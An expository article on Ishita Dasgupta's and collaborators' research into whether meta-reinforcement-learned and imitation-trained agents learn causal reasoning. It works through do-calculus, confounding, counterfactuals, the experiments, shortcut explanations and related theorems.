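# Ishita Dasgupta's research on causal reasoning in meta-learned agents and language models

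## What is causal reasoning, and how could an agent learn it?

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what and using that knowledge to predict the results of actions. Statisticians and computer scientists have a formal theory of how to do it. Ishita Dasgupta, who works between cognitive science and machine learning, co-wrote two papers on whether a neural network can learn to find and use causes without having that theory built in. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) used rewards to train agents on thousands of small causal systems. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and puts out actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave agents only the records of an expert's experiments to imitate, which they compared to trying to "learn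 to be a scientist by only reading a textbook". They then ran a related test on a language model.

Dasgupta received her PhD in physics from Harvard in 2020, working in Sam Gershman's computational cognitive neuroscience lab. She was then a postdoc with Tom Griffiths at Princeton and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to her résumé, the 2019 study came out of a summer 2018 internship at DeepMind. She is the first of its ten authors. Andrew Lampinen led the 2023 study, on which she is third of five. Each paper's claims belong to all its authors and concern learning and cognition, not AI safety policy.

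### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The papers also call it a causal Bayesian network or a causal DAG (directed acyclic graph). Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities across all the variables gives the probability of any complete state of the system.

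Dasgupta and colleagues explain the idea with three variables: age (A), weekly exercise (E) and heart health (H). Age affects both exercise and heart health, and exercise also affects heart health. The probability of any combination of values is therefore p(A) × p(E | A) × p(H | E, A). Age is a confounder, a common cause of exercise and heart health that would make the two correlate even if exercise had no effect on the heart.

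Some constructed numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half the population is young and half is old.

| | Share who exercise | Chance of good health with exercise | Chance of good health without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Old | 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Conditioning on exercise means looking only at the people who happen to exercise. Out of 1,000 people, 500 exercise, and 400 of those are young. Among the exercisers, 360 young people and 50 old people have good health, or 410 out of 500 (0.82). Among the 500 who do not exercise, 240 have good health (0.48). The gap between the two groups is 34 percentage points, but exercise adds only 10 in each row of the table. The rest of the gap is there because exercisers are mostly young.

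Intervening means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer have any say in it. On the graph, this cuts the arrow from age to exercise. In the product above, it deletes the factor p(E | A) and leaves the other two factors alone. Fixing exercise at some value e and summing what remains over the ages gives the adjustment formula:

p(H | do(E=e)) = Σ_A p(H | e, A) p(A)

The "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl for setting a variable rather than observing it. The formula for conditioning differs in one place:

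p(H | E=e) = Σ_A p(H | e, A) p(A | e)

Both formulas average over age, but conditioning uses the ages of the people who exercise, 80% of whom are young, while intervening uses the ages of the whole population, half of whom are young. If everyone had to exercise, the chance of good health would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and if nobody could, it would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. Survey data and the right graph are therefore enough to recover the true difference of 10 points without making anyone exercise.

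However, this adjustment requires the right causal graph. Suppose the example had the same numbers, but "young" were relabeled "fit" and "old" were relabeled "unfit", and exercise made people fit. The survey results would be the same, with 80% of exercisers fit against 20% of everyone else. But the arrow would now run from exercise to fitness, and fitness would be part of how exercise helps the heart, so the true effect of exercise would be the full increase from 0.48 to 0.82. Averaging over fitness as though it were age would leave out most of that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the general condition for a safe adjustment, the back-door criterion. The variables being averaged over must not be effects of the action, and they must block every non-causal route by which the action and the outcome could correlate.

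Causal reasoning involves finding the causal graph, which researchers call causal induction, and calculating effects from it, which they call causal inference. Formal methods usually handle the two separately. Dasgupta and colleagues wanted a network that would learn to do both at once, partly because the simplifying assumptions that make induction manageable may not suit inference.

### When the confounder is hidden

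Now suppose the survey didn't record age. We would know only that the chance of good health is 0.82 for exercisers and 0.48 for everyone else, and several explanations would fit those figures. Exercise might account for the whole gap, with no confounder. It might add 10 points, as in the table. Or it might have no effect. If young people had a 0.93 chance of good health and old people a 0.37 chance, whether or not they exercised, the survey would still show 0.82 and 0.48 after rounding. A larger survey would measure these two figures more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

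An experimenter could tell these worlds apart by tossing a coin to decide who exercises. Age could then no longer influence the choice, and the two groups would have the same mix of ages even though nobody recorded them. The experimenter would find 0.82 against 0.48 in the first world, 0.70 against 0.60 in the second, and 0.65 for both groups in the third. A randomised trial is an intervention in the sense above because it cuts the arrows into the variable under test.

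Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed probabilities. It can still give an answer for some graphs with hidden variables, but for many others, as Dasgupta and colleagues note, the only way to learn the effect of an intervention is to intervene and observe the result.

Interventions also help with the first task, finding the graph. Observational data, collected without intervening in the system, often fit several graphs even when every variable is recorded, as the fitness example shows. If there are no hidden common causes, an experimenter who can intervene can always recover the whole graph, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although this may take a separate experiment on every variable but one. An agent that can choose its own experiments can therefore learn facts that an agent limited to observational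 data may never learn, provided it can work out which experiments to run and what their results mean.

### Counterfactuals

A trial of exercise gives the average effect on a population, but not the effect on a particular person. If a woman dies of a heart attack, her doctor might wonder how healthy her heart would have been had she exercised more. This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. The woman's own history helps answer it because it reflects whatever made her unlike other people of her age and habits.

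Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps, which Dasgupta and colleagues set out for a linear version of the exercise example. In an invented rule of this kind, a heart-health score equals 100, minus half the person's age, plus 2 for each weekly hour of exercise, plus a noise term for everything else about that person. Suppose a 60-year-old woman exercised for one hour a week and scored 62.

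1. Infer her noise. The rule without noise predicts 100 − 30 + 2 = 72, so her personal term is −10.
2. Change the action. Set her exercise to five hours a week.
3. Predict again, keeping her noise. The score is 100 − 30 + 10 − 10 = 70.

60-year-olds in general would average 80 with five hours of exercise. The counterfactual answer is 10 points lower because the woman's actual score showed that something else was wrong. Nobody can rerun her past to check this figure, but the designers of a simulation can store the noise and replay the case with a different action. The 2019 study marked its agents' answers this way.

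### Two ways a network could learn this

Anyone who knows the graph can use these formulas, and a programmer could write them into a machine with no learning involved. The two studies tested different ways of producing similar behaviour through training alone.

The 2019 study used meta-reinforcement learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) introduce it with the example of a biologist who has found a new species of insect, measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose that average lengths across species centre on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best guess, calculated with probability theory, is then about 13.8 cm, which is the average of the three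 specimens shifted slightly towards 10 cm. A network can learn to make such predictions by training on a great many species, with its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) adjusted whenever it predicts badly. When Binz and colleagues trained a network this way, its predictions for a new species were close to the exact calculation.

Learning happens at two speeds in that example. The slow outer loop changes the network's weights over many tasks. The fast inner loop happens within a single task, without changing any weights. The network can learn within a task because it is recurrent, meaning that its internal activity carries over from one step to the next, so its state after three specimens depends on all three. Training shapes the weights until this activity functions as a learning procedure.

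In reinforcement learning, the training signal is reward, and the network also chooses actions. At each step it receives its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, showed that the inner procedure can be a complete reinforcement-learning method, with its own way of deciding when to explore and when to use what it has found. This method may be very different from the algorithm that trained the weights, and it will suit the kinds of task the network was trained on.

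If every training task has a different causal graph, no fixed choice of action will earn much reward. The agent needs a procedure for gathering evidence about the current graph and acting on it, and meta-learning might produce one without anyone programming in causal concepts. Dasgupta and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, which adjusts behaviour directly from rewards without building an explicit model of the environment, so any causal model would have to arise within the network's own activity. The drawback is that the learned procedure isn't written as a formula researchers can inspect, which Binz and colleagues count as perhaps the greatest weakness of meta-learning. Researchers often have to study the network as psychologists study people, through its behaviour on well-chosen tasks.

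The 2023 study used a simpler method, behavioural cloning. An expert works through many tasks and leaves a record of what it saw and did. Training adjusts the network to predict the expert's next action from the record so far. The network gets no reward during training, and it takes no actions of its own until the test. A language model learns in much the same way when it is trained to predict the next word of a text.

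Cloning has a known weakness when the network has seen only expert behaviour. The network may make a mistake that puts it in a situation no expert would have reached, where it has no example to follow. For causal reasoning, it is also unclear whether the network learns the expert's strategy or only the conclusions the expert reached in the training data. To find out, Lampinen and colleagues tested their agents on causal links that were absent from that data.

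### Passive and observational

Lampinen and colleagues distinguish passive learning from learning from observational data. Learning is passive if the learner works from a record and chooses no actions during training. Data are observational if nobody intervened on the system that produced them. A network trained by cloning learns passively, but its data can include the results of someone else's interventions, so the fact that it never acts during training does not mean it can learn only correlations.

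| | Nobody intervened | Somebody intervened |
|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses nothing | Reading a survey of exercise and heart health | Reading the report of a trial that assigned exercise by coin toss |
| The learner chooses | Picking which patients' records to look up | Running the trial |

Reading the report of the trial is as passive as reading the survey, but the report contains 0.70 and 0.60 where the survey has 0.82 and 0.48. Reading about an experiment does not reintroduce the confounding that the experiment removed. Lampinen used the same example in *Causal Inference & Reinforcement Learning with Andrew Lampinen*, an episode of the Causal Bandits Podcast, when the interviewer asked about the paper's choice of words. He said that the data in a scientific paper remain interventional, whoever reads them. The distinction between passive learning and observational data is a large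 part of the 2023 paper's answer to Pearl, who had argued that a system trained only on data cannot go beyond association.

The lower left cell of the table is easy to overlook. A doctor who picks out the records of people who exercise a great deal is making an active choice, and may learn faster for it, but those people are still mostly young. The 2019 study included agents in just this position, free to choose what to look at but unable to change it. (Its authors call such data "passive observations", a use of "passive" that the later paper's distinction rules out.)

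## Can an agent learn to reason about causes from reward alone?

In each episode of the 2019 study, Dasgupta and colleagues gave an agent four chances to gather evidence about a new causal graph and then rewarded it for predicting the effect of an intervention.

### The task

Each graph has five variables, or nodes, in a fixed order. Arrows can run only from an earlier node to a later one, so there are ten possible arrows and no loops. Each possible arrow has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no arrow, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. A node's value is the sum of its direct causes' values, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without intervention, the values usually stay close to zero.

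The agent sees only four of the five nodes. The hidden node is always a root node, meaning it has no causes, and it can confound the others.

An episode has five steps:

1. In each of the first four steps, the agent selects a visible node and sees the values of all four. In the interventional version of the task, selecting a node sets it to +5.
2. Just before the fifth step, the agent receives a signal marking one visible node at random. The environment will set this node to −5.
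3. In the fifth step, the quiz, the agent picks a node. Its reward is that node's value.

Without noise, one intervention on each visible node is generally enough to work out the graph, so the agent gets four steps to gather evidence. An agent that picks at random in the quiz earns −1.25 on average, because one node in four is worth −5 and the others average zero. Avoiding the marked node raises the average to zero. A comparison agent with no memory of earlier steps learned to avoid it but averaged only 0.08. To earn more, an agent has to predict how setting the marked node to −5 affects the others.

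The main agents used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 192 hidden units. The researchers trained them with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which the network both chooses actions and estimates the reward to expect, and training makes an action more likely if it earns more than the estimate. They then froze the weights and tested the agents on 408 held-out graphs. These were 12 random graphs plus every version of them with the node labels rearranged, so the agents had never trained on the same structures with different labels.

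### Why correlation picks the wrong node

Here is a constructed graph of this kind. A is hidden, the other four nodes are visible, and every node has equal noise on top of these rules:

- B = A
- K = −A
- E = K − A
- F = A − B

In the quiz, the environment sets B to −5. An agent that reasons by correlation would treat this as a case where B happened to be −5. B is A plus noise, and A and the noise have equal variance, so the best guess is that half of the −5 came from A. The agent would then estimate A = −2.5, K = 2.5, E = 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 and F = −2.5 + 5 = 2.5, and pick E.

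However, the intervention set B to −5, so B's value is no evidence about A. A stays near zero, and so do K and E. F is 0 − (−5) = 5.

| | A (hidden) | K | E | F | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B happens to be −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | E |
| The environment sets B to −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | F |

Picking E earns about 0, while picking F earns about 5.

### The three experiments

In the first experiment, the agents couldn't intervene. The most important ones were the "conditional" agents, which could select a node and see an informative case where that node happened to be +5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared them with a calculation that used the exact joint distribution of all the nodes to pick the node with the highest expected value given that the marked node was −5. No strategy based only on correlation can do better. The conditional agent saw just four cases per graph and still earned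 more (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap).

The agent beat the correlational calculation only when the marked node had a parent (a direct cause), as the theory predicts. Without a parent, there are no arrows for the intervention to cut, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. In *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a shorter version for a NeurIPS 2019 workshop, Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues further divided the cases with a parent and found a significant advantage only where there was no hidden confounding. This also fits the theory, since observational data generally can't settle the confounded cases.

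In the second experiment, agents could intervene, which helped only marginally overall (p = 0.06). But when a hidden confounder affected the marked node, as in the constructed graph, the interventional agent did clearly better than the conditional one (p = 10⁻⁵). In the workshop version, the interventional agent's score was close to the best possible, with or without confounding.

In the third experiment, the quiz was counterfactual. The agent had to say which node would have been highest in the last evidence-gathering step if the intervention had been different and the noise the same. Suppose that the last step in the constructed graph set K to +5, and that B was 0.15 and F was −0.08. If K had been −5 instead, E would have been about −5, but B and F would have kept their values because they don't depend on K. An agent that takes account of the noise therefore picks B, while one that ignores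 it expects both B and F to be zero and can only guess between them.

The counterfactual agent earned more than the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), and the whole gain came from cases like this one, where several nodes tied on average and noise determined which was highest. It is less clear whether the agent had learned Pearl's three-step method. In the example, it would only need to remember that B was slightly higher than F a moment ago. It would need to work out the noise and add it back only for nodes that the change of intervention affects.

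In all three experiments, agents that chose which nodes to select did better than agents whose selections were random. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as learning good experiment design, but beating random selection doesn't require much design. If each selection is random and independent, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that four steps never include the node that the quiz will mark. An agent could avoid this by selecting each of the four nodes once in a fixed order, regardless of what it observed. Comparing the trained agents with one that did this would have better tested whether they adapted their experiments to the evidence.

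The researchers also tried six-node graphs, of which there are about 14 million. As before, agents with ordinary observations earned the least reward, followed by conditional, interventional and then counterfactual agents, which earned the most.

### Did the agents learn do-calculus?

Dasgupta and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that agents had learned "to perform do-calculus". The experiment showed that the agents' choices were closer to the answers do-calculus gives than they could have come by using correlation alone. The conclusion is a strong claim, because many procedures could produce that pattern.

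Dasgupta and colleagues are more careful in the workshop version, where they describe "a form of causal reasoning" and strategies that can be more or less "causally-aware", depending on the agent's training data. They compare the agents to people, who also often drift from correct causal inference towards association.

They also point out a shortcut in their task. The quiz used −5 rather than +5 so that agents couldn't just memorise the results of their interventions. But the effects in these graphs are linear, so setting a node to −5 gives roughly the negative of what the agent saw when it set that node to +5.

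In the constructed graph, an agent that sets B to +5 sees K and E near 0 and F near −5. When the quiz marks B, the agent can recall those values, flip the signs and correctly pick F, without knowing that A exists or which way any arrow points. An agent that has tried each visible node once can answer every quiz question this way. The second experiment was meant to show agents resolving hidden confounders, but an agent using this shortcut would not need to reason about them, because its own interventions had already removed their influence from the data.

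The workshop paper raises the shortcut to explain why the conditional agent did worse than the interventional agent even in unconfounded cases, where it had enough information in principle. The paper suggests that interventional data are easier to use because the agent need only recall one observation, whereas the conditional agent must combine several. In the main paper, interventions had an advantage only in confounded cases.

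Sign-flipping can't explain the conditional agent's success. In the constructed graph, when B happens to be +5, K is −2.5, E is −5 and F is −2.5. Flipping the signs gives 2.5, 5 and 2.5, so an agent that only flipped signs would pick E, as the correlational calculation does. The conditional agent beat that calculation, so it must have had some way of telling causes from effects. I think this is the paper's best evidence that something like causal inference was going on.

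But the agent may have relied on a quirk of the task. Suppose X causes Y with a weight of 1 and both have the same amount of noise. When X happens to be 5, Y averages 5, but when Y happens to be 5, X averages only 2.5. The agent could learn that half-sized values mark causes and ignore them in the quiz. This would be a real inference about the direction of an arrow, but it would stop working if the noise varied from node to node.

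Dasgupta and colleagues offer their more complex graphs as partial evidence that the agent doesn't rely on the sign-flipping shortcut. In one set, each cause contributes its value plus its square. If a node has one parent, with a weight of 1, it averages 30 when the parent is +5 and 20 when the parent is −5. Flipping the sign of the first result would predict −30 for the second, so the literal shortcut fails badly. Yet the interventional agent still did much better than agents with only observations.

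But a slightly different shortcut still works. Effects keep their sign in these graphs, so an agent can usually pick whichever node was highest when it set the marked node to +5. The researchers also didn't test the conditional agents, whose performance sign-flipping can't explain, on these harder graphs, because the conditional distributions were hard to calculate. A more direct test would mark a node that the agent had never set. The agent would then have to combine the effects of its other interventions, because it would have no single observation to copy.

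### What might the network have learned?

An agent can score well on held-out tasks by learning the structure behind them or by learning the statistical patterns that structure produces. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Players uncovered tiles on a 7 × 7 grid, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles formed chains, trees or loops generated by simple rules. For comparison, the researchers trained a network to predict each tile from the others and used it to generate boards with similar statistics but no underlying rule.

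People did better on the rule-based boards, with no previous training on the game. The meta-learned agents, each trained on a million episodes of one type of board, did better on the boards without rules. When the researchers gave an agent a layer suited to spatial patterns, it did better than people on the boards without rules but still did worse than them on the rule-based ones. The agents had learned something that carried over to new boards, but apparently not the rules. This result shows that success on held-out graphs is weak evidence of causal reasoning by itself, and that the comparisons with the correlational calculation matter more. It doesn't show that the 2019 agents also relied on surface statistics, because these boards aren't causal graphs.

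Three of the 2019 authors also worked on a harder test, *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), a video game in which potions transform stones according to hidden causal rules that change every episode. An ideal player that reasons over all 167,424 possible sets of rules scores 284 on average, and a player that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its top value scores 146. Two strong agents of the time scored 140 and 156. Removing the 3D graphics and movement made no real difference, so the difficulty wasn't just in seeing or handling the objects. The researchers concluded that the agent they analysed had learned a "structure-blind heuristic strategy".

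On the other side, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained. Anyone who knew the agent's best choice under every relevant change could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its reward. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

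The proof finds the points where the agent switches from one choice to another. In the constructed graph, suppose the environment sets B to −5 with probability p and otherwise sets K to 1. F then averages 5p, while K and E average 1 − p, so F becomes the best choice when p passes 1/6. If B had twice as strong an effect on F, the switch would come at 1/11. The switching point therefore reveals the strength of the effect, and enough such points reveal the whole model.

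The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all "local" interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and under all random mixtures of them.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without this condition.
- The result covers "almost all" environments, which leaves out some finely tuned exceptions.

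The 2019 quiz meets the second condition, because picking a node doesn't change its value. It falls far short of the first, because it has only four interventions, all to −5. With four nodes to choose from each time, there are at most 4⁴ = 256 sets of answers for 59,049 graphs. On average, at least 230 graphs share each set, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent knew which graph it was in. The third condition is also a problem, because weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1 are the kind of special case that "almost all" can leave out.

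Even where a theorem like this applies, it concerns the information in an agent's choices rather than how the agent makes them. In a related proof, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve many multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. They also show that an agent with only one-step goals can be optimal without encoding such a model.

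Another approach is to reward the agent for recovering the causal graph itself. In *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022) trained an agent that could intervene or edit its current estimate of the graph by adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. At the end of each episode, it lost reward for every missing or extra arrow. They also varied the size of the noise, because with simpler settings the variables' variances can reveal their causal order.

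In a first test with two graphs that look identical without intervention, the agent learned to make the one intervention that separates them and drew the right graph every time. On held-out graphs with three variables, it averaged 1.28 errors, compared with 4.43 for random graphs and 2.50 for the best of three existing methods. A version that couldn't intervene averaged 2.6 errors. With four variables, the agent averaged 3.60 errors, barely fewer than the best existing method's 3.72 and not far below the 4.80 for random graphs.

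The 2019 agents came close to the best possible quiz score on five-node graphs after four interventions, while this agent used about 17 interventions on three variables and still got some arrows wrong. Its task was harder in other ways, since the weights could take any value between −1 and 1. But one would expect this gap if answering the quiz takes much less knowledge than drawing the graph.

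## Can an agent learn to experiment by imitating someone else's experiments?

Unlike the 2019 agents, those of Lampinen and colleagues learned only by behavioural cloning, from records of an expert's experiments.

### Why it could work

Suppose the training data are an expert's records from many different causal graphs. The paper argues as follows:

1. In every record, the expert first intervenes on each variable. It then uses what it found to reach a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible.
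2. The first stage is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy, and an agent that has learned it should also carry it out on a new graph.
3. The routine reveals the new graph. The agent then has the information it needs, even if that graph never appeared in training.
4. Nothing in principle stops the agent from using this information to choose the best action.

The agent only has to learn a procedure from the records. They don't need to contain facts about the new graph, because the agent collects those itself. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of training as imitating "an algorithm rather than a policy", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

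The third step is somewhat idealised. With noise, one intervention per variable gives only a rough estimate of each effect. If causes interacted, the expert would also have to set several variables at once. Lampinen and colleagues say their routine isn't the most efficient, and that they chose it for clarity.

The fourth step shows only that the information is available. Cloning trains the network to match the expert on the training graphs, and many rules could do that but still fail on new ones. Whether the second stage generalises therefore has to be tested experimentally.

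### The causal-graph experiment

Each graph had five variables, A to E, all visible to the agent. Each variable had at most two causes, with weights between −2 and 2. To compute a variable's value, the environment added its weighted causes and some noise, then divided the total by five if it was negative. The agent could set any variable to +4 or −4. It had five steps for experiments, then two attempts to maximise a variable the environment specified.

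The expert was a program that started its experiments at a random variable, went through the others in order, and chose +4 or −4 at random each time. It then took the best action for the goal. The agent was a Transformer-XL, a network with a memory for long sequences that is related to the networks behind language models.

In the 1,277 graph structures used for training, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test graphs, D was on the main route to E. D was the best variable to set in one test condition, while in the other, a variable further up the route might be better.

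This test is hard because the expert never had a reason to set D during training when the goal was E. A network that learned never to use D for E would have copied the expert perfectly and then failed the test. The network also had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, and nothing in its design indicated that D could play the same role as A or B. The agents still earned close to the maximum reward in both conditions.

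Simpler strategies can also earn a good deal of reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agents' choices in the second stage with four of them. Two are heuristics based on the experiments:

- The "value" heuristic repeats whichever intervention gave the goal variable its highest value.
- The "change" heuristic finds the intervention that changed the goal variable most, and flips its sign if the change was downward.

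The other two fit regressions to the values the agent saw and pick the variable with the steepest slope. One fits a separate regression for each variable, while the other controls for the remaining variables.

The change heuristic is much like the sign-flipping shortcut in the 2019 task. It can fail here because negative values are shrunk. In a constructed, noise-free graph, C = 1.5A + 0.5B and the goal is to maximise C.

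| Experiment | Total before shrinking | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to −4 | −6 | −1.2 |
| Set B to +4 | 2 | 2 |

Given these two experiments, both heuristics lead to B = +4, which earns 2. The best action is A = +4, which the agent has never tried. It would earn 6, while setting C itself to +4 would earn 4.

The agents matched the expert significantly more often than they matched any of the four simpler strategies. When the researchers removed the shrinking, so that all effects were linear, the simpler strategies came closer to the expert and the agents' advantage was smaller. This is expected because sign-flipping works well in linear graphs.

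A better shortcut might still work in some of the nonlinear graphs. An agent could multiply negative results by five before comparing them, which would turn −1.2 into −6 and lead it to A = +4. But this fails on longer routes, because negative values shrink at every step. If D affects C and C affects E, each with a weight of 1.5, setting D to −4 leaves E at −0.36. The shortcut would predict E = 1.8 for D = +4, but the true value is 9. To get this right, an agent has to combine the experiment on D, which moved C, with the experiment on C, which moved E. Separate scores for graphs with these longer routes would be better evidence of reasoning over the graph than the overall match rate.

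### Choosing what to test

Testing every variable isn't practical when there are many. A second version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode. A signal marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. As before, the researchers kept some causal links out of the training data, and this time they also kept out some sets of five. The agents soon learned to test each marked variable once and leave the others alone, even for sets they had never seen, and they then used the results well.

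They also beat the correlational strategies by a wide margin here, but this means little because with only five experiments, at least one of the five irrelevant variables will often correlate with the goal by chance.

Lampinen and colleagues call this adaptive experimentation, but the agent adapts to a signal indicating what to test, and the result of one experiment doesn't affect its choice of the next. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) used comparisons between pairs of candidate interventions to train a system to choose each intervention based on earlier results. On five-variable graphs, its median error was 0.61, versus 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method with the same number of interventions.

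### Where it breaks

Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested some agents that skipped the first stage, where the experiments took place, and others that could only watch the variables change by themselves. The agents that watched did better than those that skipped the stage, but both groups did much worse than agents that could intervene. Imitation had taught the agents how to find causes, but they still needed to intervene to find the causes in each test.

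The agents also generalised less well to the same test graphs when they trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277. With 195, they did poorly and got worse as training went on, a sign of overfitting. Each structure came with endless combinations of weights, so the agents weren't short of examples. The routine of experiments is just as easy to copy from 195 structures, so the difficulty was probably in the second stage, which the argument leaves open.

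The agents coped better with changes in how causes combine. Those trained on linear graphs still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

### Learning from explanations

In the graph experiments, the agent could observe every variable directly. The odd-one-out task is closer to ordinary experience, because the agent sees only an image of objects and has to work out what matters. The task comes from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), whose third author is Dasgupta.

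In the version with experiments, each episode has four trials. Throughout the episode, the agent earns a reward for choosing the object that is unique in one dimension (colour, shape or texture), but it isn't told which dimension. At the start of each of the first three trials, no object is unique in any way. The agent has a "magic wand" that can change one feature of one object per trial. It might turn one of several identical green pentagons pink and pick it up. If that earns a reward, colour is the right dimension. In the fourth trial there is no wand, and a different object is unique in each dimension. The agent has to use what it has learned to pick the right one.

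In the harder version, features start out in pairs. If there are two squares and two triangles, turning one square into a triangle leaves the other square unique, so the agent has to change one object and pick up another.

The 2021 agents trained on reward alone chose correctly in 24% of easy episodes and 25% of hard ones, about what guessing among four objects would give. Agents that also had to predict a written explanation of each outcome during training, such as "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares", reached 97% and 90%. These agents only had to predict the explanations, so they didn't need them at test time.

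Explanations drawn at random from other situations were useless, so this gain didn't come just from having more to predict. In the experiment task, explanations helped only if they also responded to what the agent had just done. In a simpler version of the task, supplying them as input instead of as a target didn't help, perhaps because a network can ignore its inputs more easily than its targets. The agents had to learn to experiment at test time, but the explanations used in training named the hidden dimension outright, which was far more help than the 2019 agents had from reward alone.

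In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents by imitation instead of reward. The expert they imitated tried colour, shape and texture in order until it found the right dimension, then stuck with it. The agents did well with new combinations of features, and also when all three dimensions started in the harder, paired arrangement, though at most two had during training. Explanations helped again, but less than they had for the reward-trained agents. In a July 2023 talk, Lampinen suggested that this was because watching an expert already reveals more about the task.

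When the training data were ambiguous, explanations also influenced which feature the agents relied on. In another experiment from 2021, without the wand, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. The researchers then tested them on sets in which a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose the object unique in that feature 95.5% of the time for colour, 87.5% for shape and 86% for texture. The 2023 agents, which learned by imitation, also followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned.

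This overcomes confounding in a limited sense. The agents didn't discover which feature caused the reward, because the data didn't contain that information. They followed the explanations, and presumably would have followed wrong ones just as readily. Lampinen made a similar point in his talk, saying that explanations have to be present and accurate to help, and that not every explanation on the internet is right.

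In a recent parallel from language models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. But this kind of influence may not last, because in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training.

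### When the expert knows more than the record shows

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had argued that imitating records alone can't produce a good adaptive agent in general. (Pedro Ortega was also an author of the 2019 study.) Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, so the opened box contains the prize in every record. An agent trained on these records doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it treats its own guess as an informed choice.

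The prize's location is a confounder because it determines both which box the expert opens and what the expert finds. The agent's own choice is an intervention, so it doesn't depend on the location, but the agent conditions on it as if it did.

A second example shows how this can keep an agent from learning. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut machine 3's odds of being the best, relative to each other machine, to a third of what they were. But the imitator also treats its own choice of machine 3 as evidence, as if an expert had made it. An expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so the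 relative odds double instead (6 × 1/3 = 2). The imitator's probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, the imitator played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although machine 1 was the best.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this repetition "latching". More records of the same kind won't prevent it, because the hidden knowledge affects all of them.

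The problem is much smaller in the 2023 experiments because of how the expert got its knowledge. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for an action and o for its outcome. An agent that conditions on its own action calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The error comes from the middle factor, the evidence in the choice of action. If the expert chooses using only what is already in the record, this factor is the same for every θ and cancels out. What remains is the correct calculation for an intervention.

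The expert in the graph experiments chose the order and signs of its experiments without regard to the graph, so those choices revealed nothing about it. Its choices in the second stage did depend on the graph, but the record already contained the experiments that revealed the graph's structure. The second-stage choices could still have conveyed information that those experiments did not. The paper describes the expert as planning from the structure it inferred, but also as taking the optimal action, and with noise the optimal action can differ from the one planned.

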